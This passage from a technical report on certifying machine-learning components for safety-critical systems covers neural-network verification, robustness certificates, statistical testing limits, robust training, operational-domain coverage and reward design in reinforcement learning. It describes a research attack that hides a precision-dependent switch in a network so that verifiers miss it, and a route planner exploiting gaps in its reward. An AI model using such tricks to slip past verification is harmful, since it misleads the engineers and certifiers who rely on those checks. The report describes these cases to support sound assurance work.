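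Two units are enough to show how verifiers avoid this. Suppose a tiny network slows the truck when it drifts from the middle of an aisle. The input *x* runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and the output *y* is the reduction in speed, in metres per second:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

1. The verifier first bounds each unit separately. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This doesn't prove the property.
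2. It then splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, *x* is positive, the second unit is off, and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
3. If the first unit is off, *x* is zero or negative and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. Both cases are below 1.5, so the property holds.

The verifier used branch and bound, which discards a whole group of on/off combinations as soon as a bound shows that none of them can violate the property. It therefore never had to list all four combinations.

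Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a unit's weighted sum *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Here the first unit is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, *x* cancels and the sum is at most 1, which proves the property. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors.

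A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the range needs no split, so the difficulty of verification depends more on how many units can switch within the range than on the size of the network. Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses this to rewrite networks so that they are harder to verify but still compute the same function.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is a set of networks that researchers trained to replace the advisory tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft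 lose vertical separation.

Each network has only 300 ReLU units in six layers, but that was large for the verifiers of the time. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties with a solver called Reluplex. One property is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming towards the drone. Because the inputs are angles and speeds instead of pixels, engineers can write this rule down exactly.

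Later work checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 problems in all. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems.

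The answers included 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks broke the stated rule in a quarter of the cases. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because the rule may be stricter than safety requires, but it gives engineers an exact situation to investigate, which random tests could easily have missed.

Each proof covers only the network's advice at a single moment, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft respond. To cover the full encounter, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of the aircraft, and the result is only as reliable as that model. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a small drone controller, but it uses a second neural network to approximate the drone's movements.

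### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 answers, or 94%. The participants chose which benchmarks to include, and some benchmarks leave out questions that are too easy, so this figure doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network. The individual results are more useful:

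| Task | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety rules for small controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
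| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

*(Results for α,β-CROWN.)*

The largest network, VGG16, was one of the easier ones to verify, although its 138 million weights are about 2,000 times as many as the transformers have. Some of its 18 questions allowed a change to only one pixel, so a supplier who advertises a proof about a network of this size should also state the range of inputs the proof covers. The transformers were unusually small but harder to verify, because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU.

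The benchmark results for controllers and aircraft parts are more encouraging for certification. The controller benchmark requires its safety rules to hold over the entire set of states, and three tools solved every instance. The aircraft benchmark includes rules such as requiring a part's predicted life to fall within a certain range when the sensor readings fall within theirs. These are real requirements, and similar proofs should be feasible for many small networks that take sensor readings as input.

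The closest benchmark to the truck's person detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one of its boxes to keep identifying the same object when the image changes slightly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Proving it in all 72 still wouldn't address the truck's main risk, which is missing a worker, because the property only covers objects the network has already found.

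Provable robustness can also reduce accuracy. Another benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were also robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved only 60.3% were also robust. Across six networks and 60,000 questions, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of the questions within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

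### Faster certificates for larger networks

Engineers can avoid branch and bound by using a single number for how sensitive a network is. This Lipschitz constant *L* is a limit on how fast the gap between the scores of two classes can change as the input moves. An image is certifiably robust if its winning class leads every other class by a margin *m* that satisfies

$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

If the margin is 3, *L* is 8 and ε is 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 2.4, so the label is safe. Engineers calculate *L* once, from limits on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Checking each image then takes milliseconds. Murray notes that other researchers have applied such certificates to models with billions of parameters.

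Using a single *L* makes the method fast but less precise, because *L* has to cover the steepest part of the whole network. On handwritten digits, a network from earlier work by Tobler and colleagues classified 98.4% of images correctly, and the method certified 95.4% as both correct and robust. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.7% and 36.0%. At least part of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the loose bound, because attacks found real weaknesses in only a third of the images and a fifth were neither certified nor refuted.

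Randomised smoothing needs no information about the network's structure, so it works for any classifier:

1. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each one.
2. The network classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the count, engineers calculate a figure *p* that is very likely to be below the true probability of that label.
4. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for any total change up to *R*.

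$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "person". At 99.9% confidence, *p* is about 98.6%, which gives a radius of about 0.55. A change of that size could alter one pixel value by half its range. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical colour image, it would alter each by less than half a brightness level.

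The certificate is statistical, because an unlucky set of noisy copies could make *p* too high. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of that is at most one in 1,000 for each image, so a set of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten such errors. A certifier might accept this, since other safety evidence is statistical too, but the certificate shouldn't be described as a proof that covers every case.

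The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original network. With 10,000 copies of each frame and ten frames a second, the truck would have to run its detector 100,000 times a second to use the vote. More noise increases the radius but makes people harder to recognise.

### The families compared

| Family | Main method of proof | Cost | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Calculate the worst case directly | One pass through the weights | Almost nothing |
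| Single trees | Check the leaves | One check per leaf or pair of leaves | Only extremely large trees |
| Tree ensembles | Bound the total, then split the range | Exponential at worst | How many leaves the range reaches |
| Curved support vector machines and Gaussian processes | Limit the slope, then split the range | Fast for a loose bound, exponential in the number of inputs for a tight one | Number of inputs |
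| Nearest neighbours | Compare distances | One pass through the training data | Whether distance means anything for the task |
| Small ReLU networks | Branch and bound | Exponential at worst, often seconds in practice | Number of units that can switch |
| Large networks | The same, or a Lipschitz or smoothing certificate | From milliseconds to hours per image | Only small changes around known images |

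For a certifier, the most important distinction is between proofs that cover the whole operational design domain and proofs that cover only the regions around test images. Linear models and single trees nearly always allow proofs over the whole domain if the engineers can state the property. Small networks with a few inputs often do too, so rejecting neural networks as a family would be a mistake. TR 5469's practice of classifying each model separately fits this evidence better than a fixed ranking of techniques.

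The evidence is uneven, though. VNN-COMP covers only neural networks, and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) found little diversity in the types of model studied in 217 papers on certification. An engineer who wants to verify a large tree ensemble will have fewer published results to compare with.

### Proofs about the code that runs

Most verifiers assume that the model uses exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result, and the order of operations can change the answer. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Working from left to right, a computer gets 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, and 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

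They used this to hide a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it received ten images at a time instead of one. None of the eight verifiers they tested caught every hidden switch, although several were built to account for rounding in their own calculations.

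These were deliberate attacks, and rounding does much less harm in ordinary networks. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained image networks and found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are smaller than people normally certify. Murray then altered the digit-reading network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered network was still 98.3% accurate, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false.

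A truck maker who trains the detector in-house can therefore worry less about rounding than one who buys the weights from a supplier. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding by requiring a larger margin. This makes little difference for images of digits, where the share certified as correct and robust falls from 95.4% to 95.3%, but on CIFAR-10 the share falls from 36.0% to 27.5% even with the most precise version. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem for small on-board processors that need lower-precision weights.

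Single trees largely avoid the issue, since they only compare inputs with stored thresholds and return a stored number. For networks, Szász and colleagues suggest a deterministic system in which the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed code. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the rounding error within a known limit. Both would be easier to implement on a dedicated truck controller than on a shared graphics processor.

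The verifier can have bugs too. At VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, had 94 results that the organisers recorded as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while no other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, and a certifier should ask for such proofs.

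### AI-written verifiers and machine-checked proofs

AI has made verification tools much quicker to build. A small team built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it came second at VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. But Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, and it performed poorly on many of the same benchmarks as α,β-CROWN. The computation needed for verification still grows exponentially in the worst case.

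Murray also used AI to develop the theory behind the rounding-aware certifier and to write its proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The experimental results came from a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows a similar gap between proof and program by defining networks inside another proof assistant, Lean, and checking certificates from outside tools against that definition. The proof still doesn't cover the low-level code that does the arithmetic.

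Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks may have tens of millions of parameters. Practical systems therefore use a specialised verifier to search for a proof, and use the proof assistant only to check the result or to connect it to the rest of the system.

Another option is to have AI write ordinary code together with a proof that the code meets its specification. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. The speaker expects these figures to improve and argues that people needn't deploy the powerful networks themselves. This approach would suit the code that keeps the route planner within permitted aisles and speeds, because engineers can state those rules exactly. It can't yet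 replace the person detector, because no such specification exists for that task.

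## What testing and robust training can show

Without such a specification, engineers must rely largely on tests to argue that the truck's person detector is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how many independent tests they can run and how closely those tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers set this chance to 5%:

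$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the engineers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure in the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

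The same rule works for hours of operation. A target of one failure in 10⁹ hours requires about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit. The table applies the rule to the highest failure rate that IEC 61508 allows at each level for functions in frequent or continuous use:

| Target | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
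| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Most critical aircraft functions | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Performance level d, which the truck standard requires for person detection, allows the same failure rate as SIL 2. The truck's makers would need about 3 million failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate by testing alone. IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though it is least practical at that level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard states that such reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

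### Two classic arguments against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and at ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time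 helps only with slow systems. Even for a program that takes one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times real time, they estimated 42 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record means to someone with no other knowledge of the system. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

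$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another 10⁹ hours. Anyone who expects it to last that long must get nearly all of their confidence from something other than those first 1,000 hours.

A good development process doesn't supply much of the confidence needed. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of being sufficiently reliable. That leaves much more doubt than a 10⁻⁹ target allows. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a good way to measure whether a new program resembles the earlier ones. The problem is at least as bad for a learned model, because retraining can change its answers on inputs the engineers didn't mean to affect.

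The highest reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much testing they can do. Later writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the two reject this reading in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

### Prior evidence, simulation and decomposition

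One way to need fewer tests is to start with good reasons for confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how far this helps with driverless cars. Suppose the developers aimed for a death rate ε, and an assessor has confidence θ, before any road tests, that they achieved it. To reach confidence *c* that the rate is below a less demanding limit *p*, the number of fatality-free miles needed is about

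$$n \approx \frac{\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \varepsilon}$$

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three implies that a driverless car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

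The formula shows why the first assessor needed less road testing. An initial confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the road test only had to roughly double the odds. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to justify the 90%. A conventional, well-verified fallback could justify it, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but a deep network's good test scores could not, because those scores are the kind of evidence in doubt.

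Changes to the system also require more testing, which uses up the saving. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and then moves to another city or gets a new software version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the change did no harm, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test.

Targets for vehicles in restricted areas may be much looser. The method needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, instead of about 3,000, to support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 miles if there is 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than that.

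Simulation provides far more miles than real driving, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that it shifts the doubt to the simulator and the program that judges each result. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out an important hazard, a billion more runs won't reduce that chance. Results from real driving can also be hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it with a model. They also show that if the logs of failures don't distinguish missed hazards from needless alarms, even a cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

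Decomposition works better when engineers can prove part of the case. The overall failure rate is

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is how often the system meets condition *i* and $p_i$ is its failure rate there. Suppose a proof covers 99% of operation, and 3,000 clean tests cover the remaining 1%. The rate in that part is at most about 0.1%, so the overall rate is at most 0.001%. Ordinary random testing would take 300,000 trials to show this. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) automates the idea for conventional programs by using symbolic analysis to settle some regions of the input space and sampling the rest. The answer is only as good as the estimate of how often each region occurs.

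Engineers can also divide the task between components. If the truck's laser scanner and brake protect 999 of every 1,000 people the camera misses, the camera can miss someone once every 1,000 hours and the truck will still meet its target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Ten trucks could collect the necessary 3,000 hours without a camera miss in under two weeks. But the scanner's success rate must be measured in scenes where the camera failed, because the same conditions can cause both to fail.

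### What counts as one test

A camera at ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, but counting each one as a trial can be badly misleading, as Patel and Jung (2026) show in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They studied networks that detect cars in lidar data and discard detections when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The target was that, on average, no more than 1% of the accepted detections in a frame should be wrong.

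Choosing a threshold for the 1% target takes at least 299 independent units of data without an error, by the exact version of the rule of three. Testing it, with a stricter error probability, takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Frames half a second apart show the same cars on the same road, so they aren't independent. Of Patel and Jung's 240 checks on thresholds in new conditions, 168 were conclusive when they counted frames, but only five were when they counted whole recordings, and none of those five concerned the 1% target.

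The truck's engineers should therefore report how many shifts, sites and people their 10,000 test images came from. If all the images came from 40 shifts, the evidence may be closer to 40 trials than to 10,000.

The frame counts also suggest that a threshold chosen in one set of conditions can fail in another. A threshold chosen in clear weather let through 9% wrong detections there and 17% in rain, although the AUROC for errors rose slightly. Thresholds that still met the 1% target in other conditions did so by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reports nothing would meet the target, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects, which for the truck is the target that protects people.

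### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far a model's true error can exceed its measured error. For a frozen model and *m* independent test examples, a simple one holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 12 errors in 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the bound puts the detector's true error rate below 1.34%. An exact binomial calculation lowers this limit to 0.19%. Neither limit depends on the size of the network.

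Bounds based on training data are more ambitious, because they would let engineers use all their data for training. But training picks one model out of a huge number, and the bound has to hold for every model it might have picked. If storing the model takes *b* bits, there are at most 2ᵇ candidates, and the bound becomes

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

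A network with a million 8-bit weights has *b* = 8 million. With 100,000 training images, the formula adds 527 percentage points to the training error, so the resulting bound is worthless because no error rate exceeds 100%. The engineers would need about 28 billion images to reduce the added amount to one point. If they could compress the network to 100,000 bits without changing its answers, the formula would still add 59 points with the original 100,000 images.

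The bound is tighter for small models, but still too loose. A 20-leaf braking tree might take 400 bits to store. With 1,000 braking tests, the bound on how often the tree's braking distance is too short would be 37 percentage points above the share observed in the tests. The engineers would learn far more by checking the 20 leaves.

EASA and the avionics company Daedalean studied generalisation in two joint projects. Their second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), has engineers evaluate performance guarantees when they run a single trained model on the test set. It warns that trying several models on the same set can invalidate the guarantees unless engineers control this carefully. In the example above, picking the best of 1,000 models on the 10,000 test images would raise the simple bound's margin from 1.2 to 2.2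 percentage points.

Cima and colleagues also say it is essential to check that operating inputs fit the distribution from development before guaranteeing performance on unseen data. This limits what a bound can contribute to a safety case, since it accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample but not for changes in operating conditions, such as new lamps, new uniforms or a dirty lens.

### Training for changed conditions

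Engineers can instead try to make the model robust to such changes. The published results come mostly from benchmarks of photographs, and the figures will have changed with newer models, but the results are still good evidence of which gains carry over.

**Data augmentation** works best when the alterations are varied. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (*AugMix*, 2020) mixed several random edits of each picture and trained the network to give consistent answers. This cut the error from 28.4% to 12.4% on a standard test of small photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, although the training edits did not include those corruptions. Narrower augmentation transfers badly. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018) found that networks trained on one distortion beat people on it but did very poorly on others, even on another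 kind of noise that looks similar to the human eye.

**Pretraining** on large, varied data has produced the biggest gains in new environments. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on shifted data. The truck's engineers could lose some robustness in the same way when they tune a pretrained detector on images from one warehouse.

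**Adversarial training** looks for the most damaging small change *d* to each image and trains the network to get the altered image right:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(h(x+d), y)\right]$$

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved the best result at the time on CIFAR-10, about 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. About a quarter of the images were still misclassified. Withstanding these attacks also proves less than a certificate, since a better attack might succeed. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but made networks less accurate in fog and low contrast, so it could be a poor choice for a truck in a steamy loading bay.

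**Domain generalisation** methods train a network on several environments and push it towards features common to all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared such methods on seven datasets, each time testing on an environment left out of training. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Collecting images from several warehouses is still worthwhile, but these methods may add little.

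**Active data collection** directly addresses a known gap in the data, such as too few images of kneeling workers. It can't find mistakes that the model makes confidently unless another sensor or a person notices them. The chosen images also make a misleading test set because they include a far higher share of hard cases than the truck will encounter. Engineers should keep a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

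Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness gains on artificial corruptions carried over little or not at all to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. An assessor should therefore accept a robustness result as evidence only for the kind of change tested. For example, a supplier who reports good results on images with added noise still has to test the detector in a dim aisle.

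### Measuring whether the data cover the domain

Completeness means that the data include every condition in the operational design domain. Representativeness means that each condition appears about as often as it does in use. These goals conflict because a complete dataset needs many examples of rare conditions, more than a representative dataset would contain.

An unrepresentative test set can understate a detector's error. Detector A from the earlier comparison had an average error of about 0.3% when 5% of the images were dim. If the warehouse is dim 30% of the time, its true average error is about 1.3%. Engineers can correct for this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs, provided they recorded the light level and know the real frequencies.

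*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) builds those frequencies into a model of the domain and draws test cases from it at random. To measure a failure rate near *p* to within ± *d*, the number of cases needed is about

$$n = \frac{z^2 p}{d^2}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 points takes about 384,000 cases. Labelling so many real images is rarely affordable, so the method works best with simulated ones.

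The Good–Turing estimate is a simple way to estimate the chance of meeting a condition that nobody listed. If engineers sort 10,000 encounters into types and 30 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a type they have never recorded is roughly 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and they may put a person in a reflective apron in the same type as everyone else.

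Counting examples in cells of the domain quickly becomes unmanageable, so Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary from the recordings themselves. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded condition and combine the functions:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right)$$

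A condition *x* belongs to the domain if α(*x*) exceeds a threshold. The usual alternative is a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. In a test on the VCAS collision-avoidance data, the team deliberately removed one region. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in that region, while the α threshold wrongly included 4.2%, or 0.55% when the team also supplied examples of what to exclude.

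The method was much worse at recognising valid conditions. At the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for VCAS and 46% for the horizontal system, HCAS, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, that their boundary reflects where data are dense and not where operation is safe. If the truck often drove through an aisle where its detector missed people, that aisle would be well inside the boundary.

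### When better average performance counts as safety evidence

A model can become more dangerous even as its average error falls. Suppose 1% of the truck's images show someone kneeling. An update cuts the detector's overall error from 1% to 0.5%, but it now misses 20% of kneeling people instead of 10%. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adds that missed objects are often more dangerous and harder to correct than false detections, and that several errors in a row are harder to filter out than the same number scattered over time. Engineers should therefore report misses per encounter for each important condition, instead of accuracy per image.

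Even good figures of this kind need a supporting argument. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish the statistical precision of a measurement from the completeness and validity of the evidence behind it. A confidence interval describes only the precision. Someone still has to explain why the test conditions match those in the warehouse and why the labels are right.

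If those conditions are met, test results can be the main evidence at SIL 1, where a fleet can accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed. At SIL 2, they can be the main evidence only if the makers have a large fleet, freeze the model for months and keep a conventional fallback in place while they collect the data. From SIL 3 upwards, testing can reveal faults and support other evidence, but testing alone can't establish a learned component's failure rate. Functions that act only on rare demands are easier to test, because SIL 2 then allows one failure in 100 demands and about 300 independent trials without a failure are enough.

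Aviation's draft standard for machine learning, ED-324, stops at a similar point. Regulators generally allow failures with major effects (DAL C) up to once in 100,000 flight hours, the same rate as SIL 1. The next category, DAL B, is 100 times stricter, and showing that a system meets it would take 30 million test hours without a failure.

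## Reinforcement learning, learning in service and general-purpose models

Most certification schemes exclude or restrict reinforcement learning, learning in service and general-purpose models such as large language models. Certifiers assume that the product in service is the one engineers verified. Learning in service violates that assumption, and earlier test results provide little evidence about a model that has since changed. Reinforcement learning violates the assumption that somebody can define the right answers and collect representative inputs before training starts. With general-purpose models, the manufacturer often doesn't know what the model learned from and can't list everything it might do.

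### A reward is an incomplete specification

A reinforcement-learning program learns what its designers want only through the reward. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a program that learned to direct simulated aircraft. The program's reward has three parts: keeping aircraft near the centre of their routes, keeping them apart, and avoiding excessive or oscillating commands.

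When designers add such terms together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose the truck's route planner loses one point for every second of a trip and 20 points for passing within a metre of a person. A shortcut through a busy aisle saves ten seconds but has a 30% chance of such a pass, an average loss of six points. The best policy under this reward therefore always takes the shortcut. The algorithm has worked correctly, but the designers have made a near miss equivalent to a 20-second delay, probably without thinking of it that way.

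A higher penalty would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with dangers the designers left out. If the reward has no term for blocking a fire exit, the planner will stop in front of one whenever that saves time. Mistakes in rewards are also harder to spot than mistakes in labels, because an assessor can look at an image and judge its label, but few people can read a list of rewards and predict the behaviour that will maximise them.

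*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS guidance to reinforcement learning. Engineers build the safety argument in repeated rounds, which suits reinforcement learning because a term missing from the reward function may only become obvious once a trained policy has exploited the omission.

### Simulators and sequences of decisions

A policy makes many errors while it learns by trial and error, so designers usually train it in a simulator. The air traffic program's simulator predicts flight paths using records of more than 20 million flights. A truck maker is unlikely to have comparable data on how people walk around a warehouse.

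Slides from SERC (2025), an American systems-engineering research centre, show how much performance can drop when conditions differ from those in training. A policy that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles succeeded 100% of the time in its baseline conditions, but only 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised its success rate in wind to 95%. That still leaves one failure in 20, and training with wind may not help in other conditions that were not simulated.

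Testing decisions one at a time also misses part of the problem, because each decision affects the situations that follow. A trip with 100 decisions and four options at each has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Even if each decision has only an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a shift with 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one that is.

Retraining a planner can also make existing recordings unrepresentative of what the truck will encounter, because the new policy may send it down different aisles. A person detector's test images remain useful after retraining, because the detector doesn't choose where the truck goes.

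### Constrained training

Constrained training separates danger from the rest of the reward. Each step *t* can have a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within a limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

A common method multiplies a measure of danger by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit on danger. Designers therefore choose how much danger is acceptable and do not have to guess the weight.

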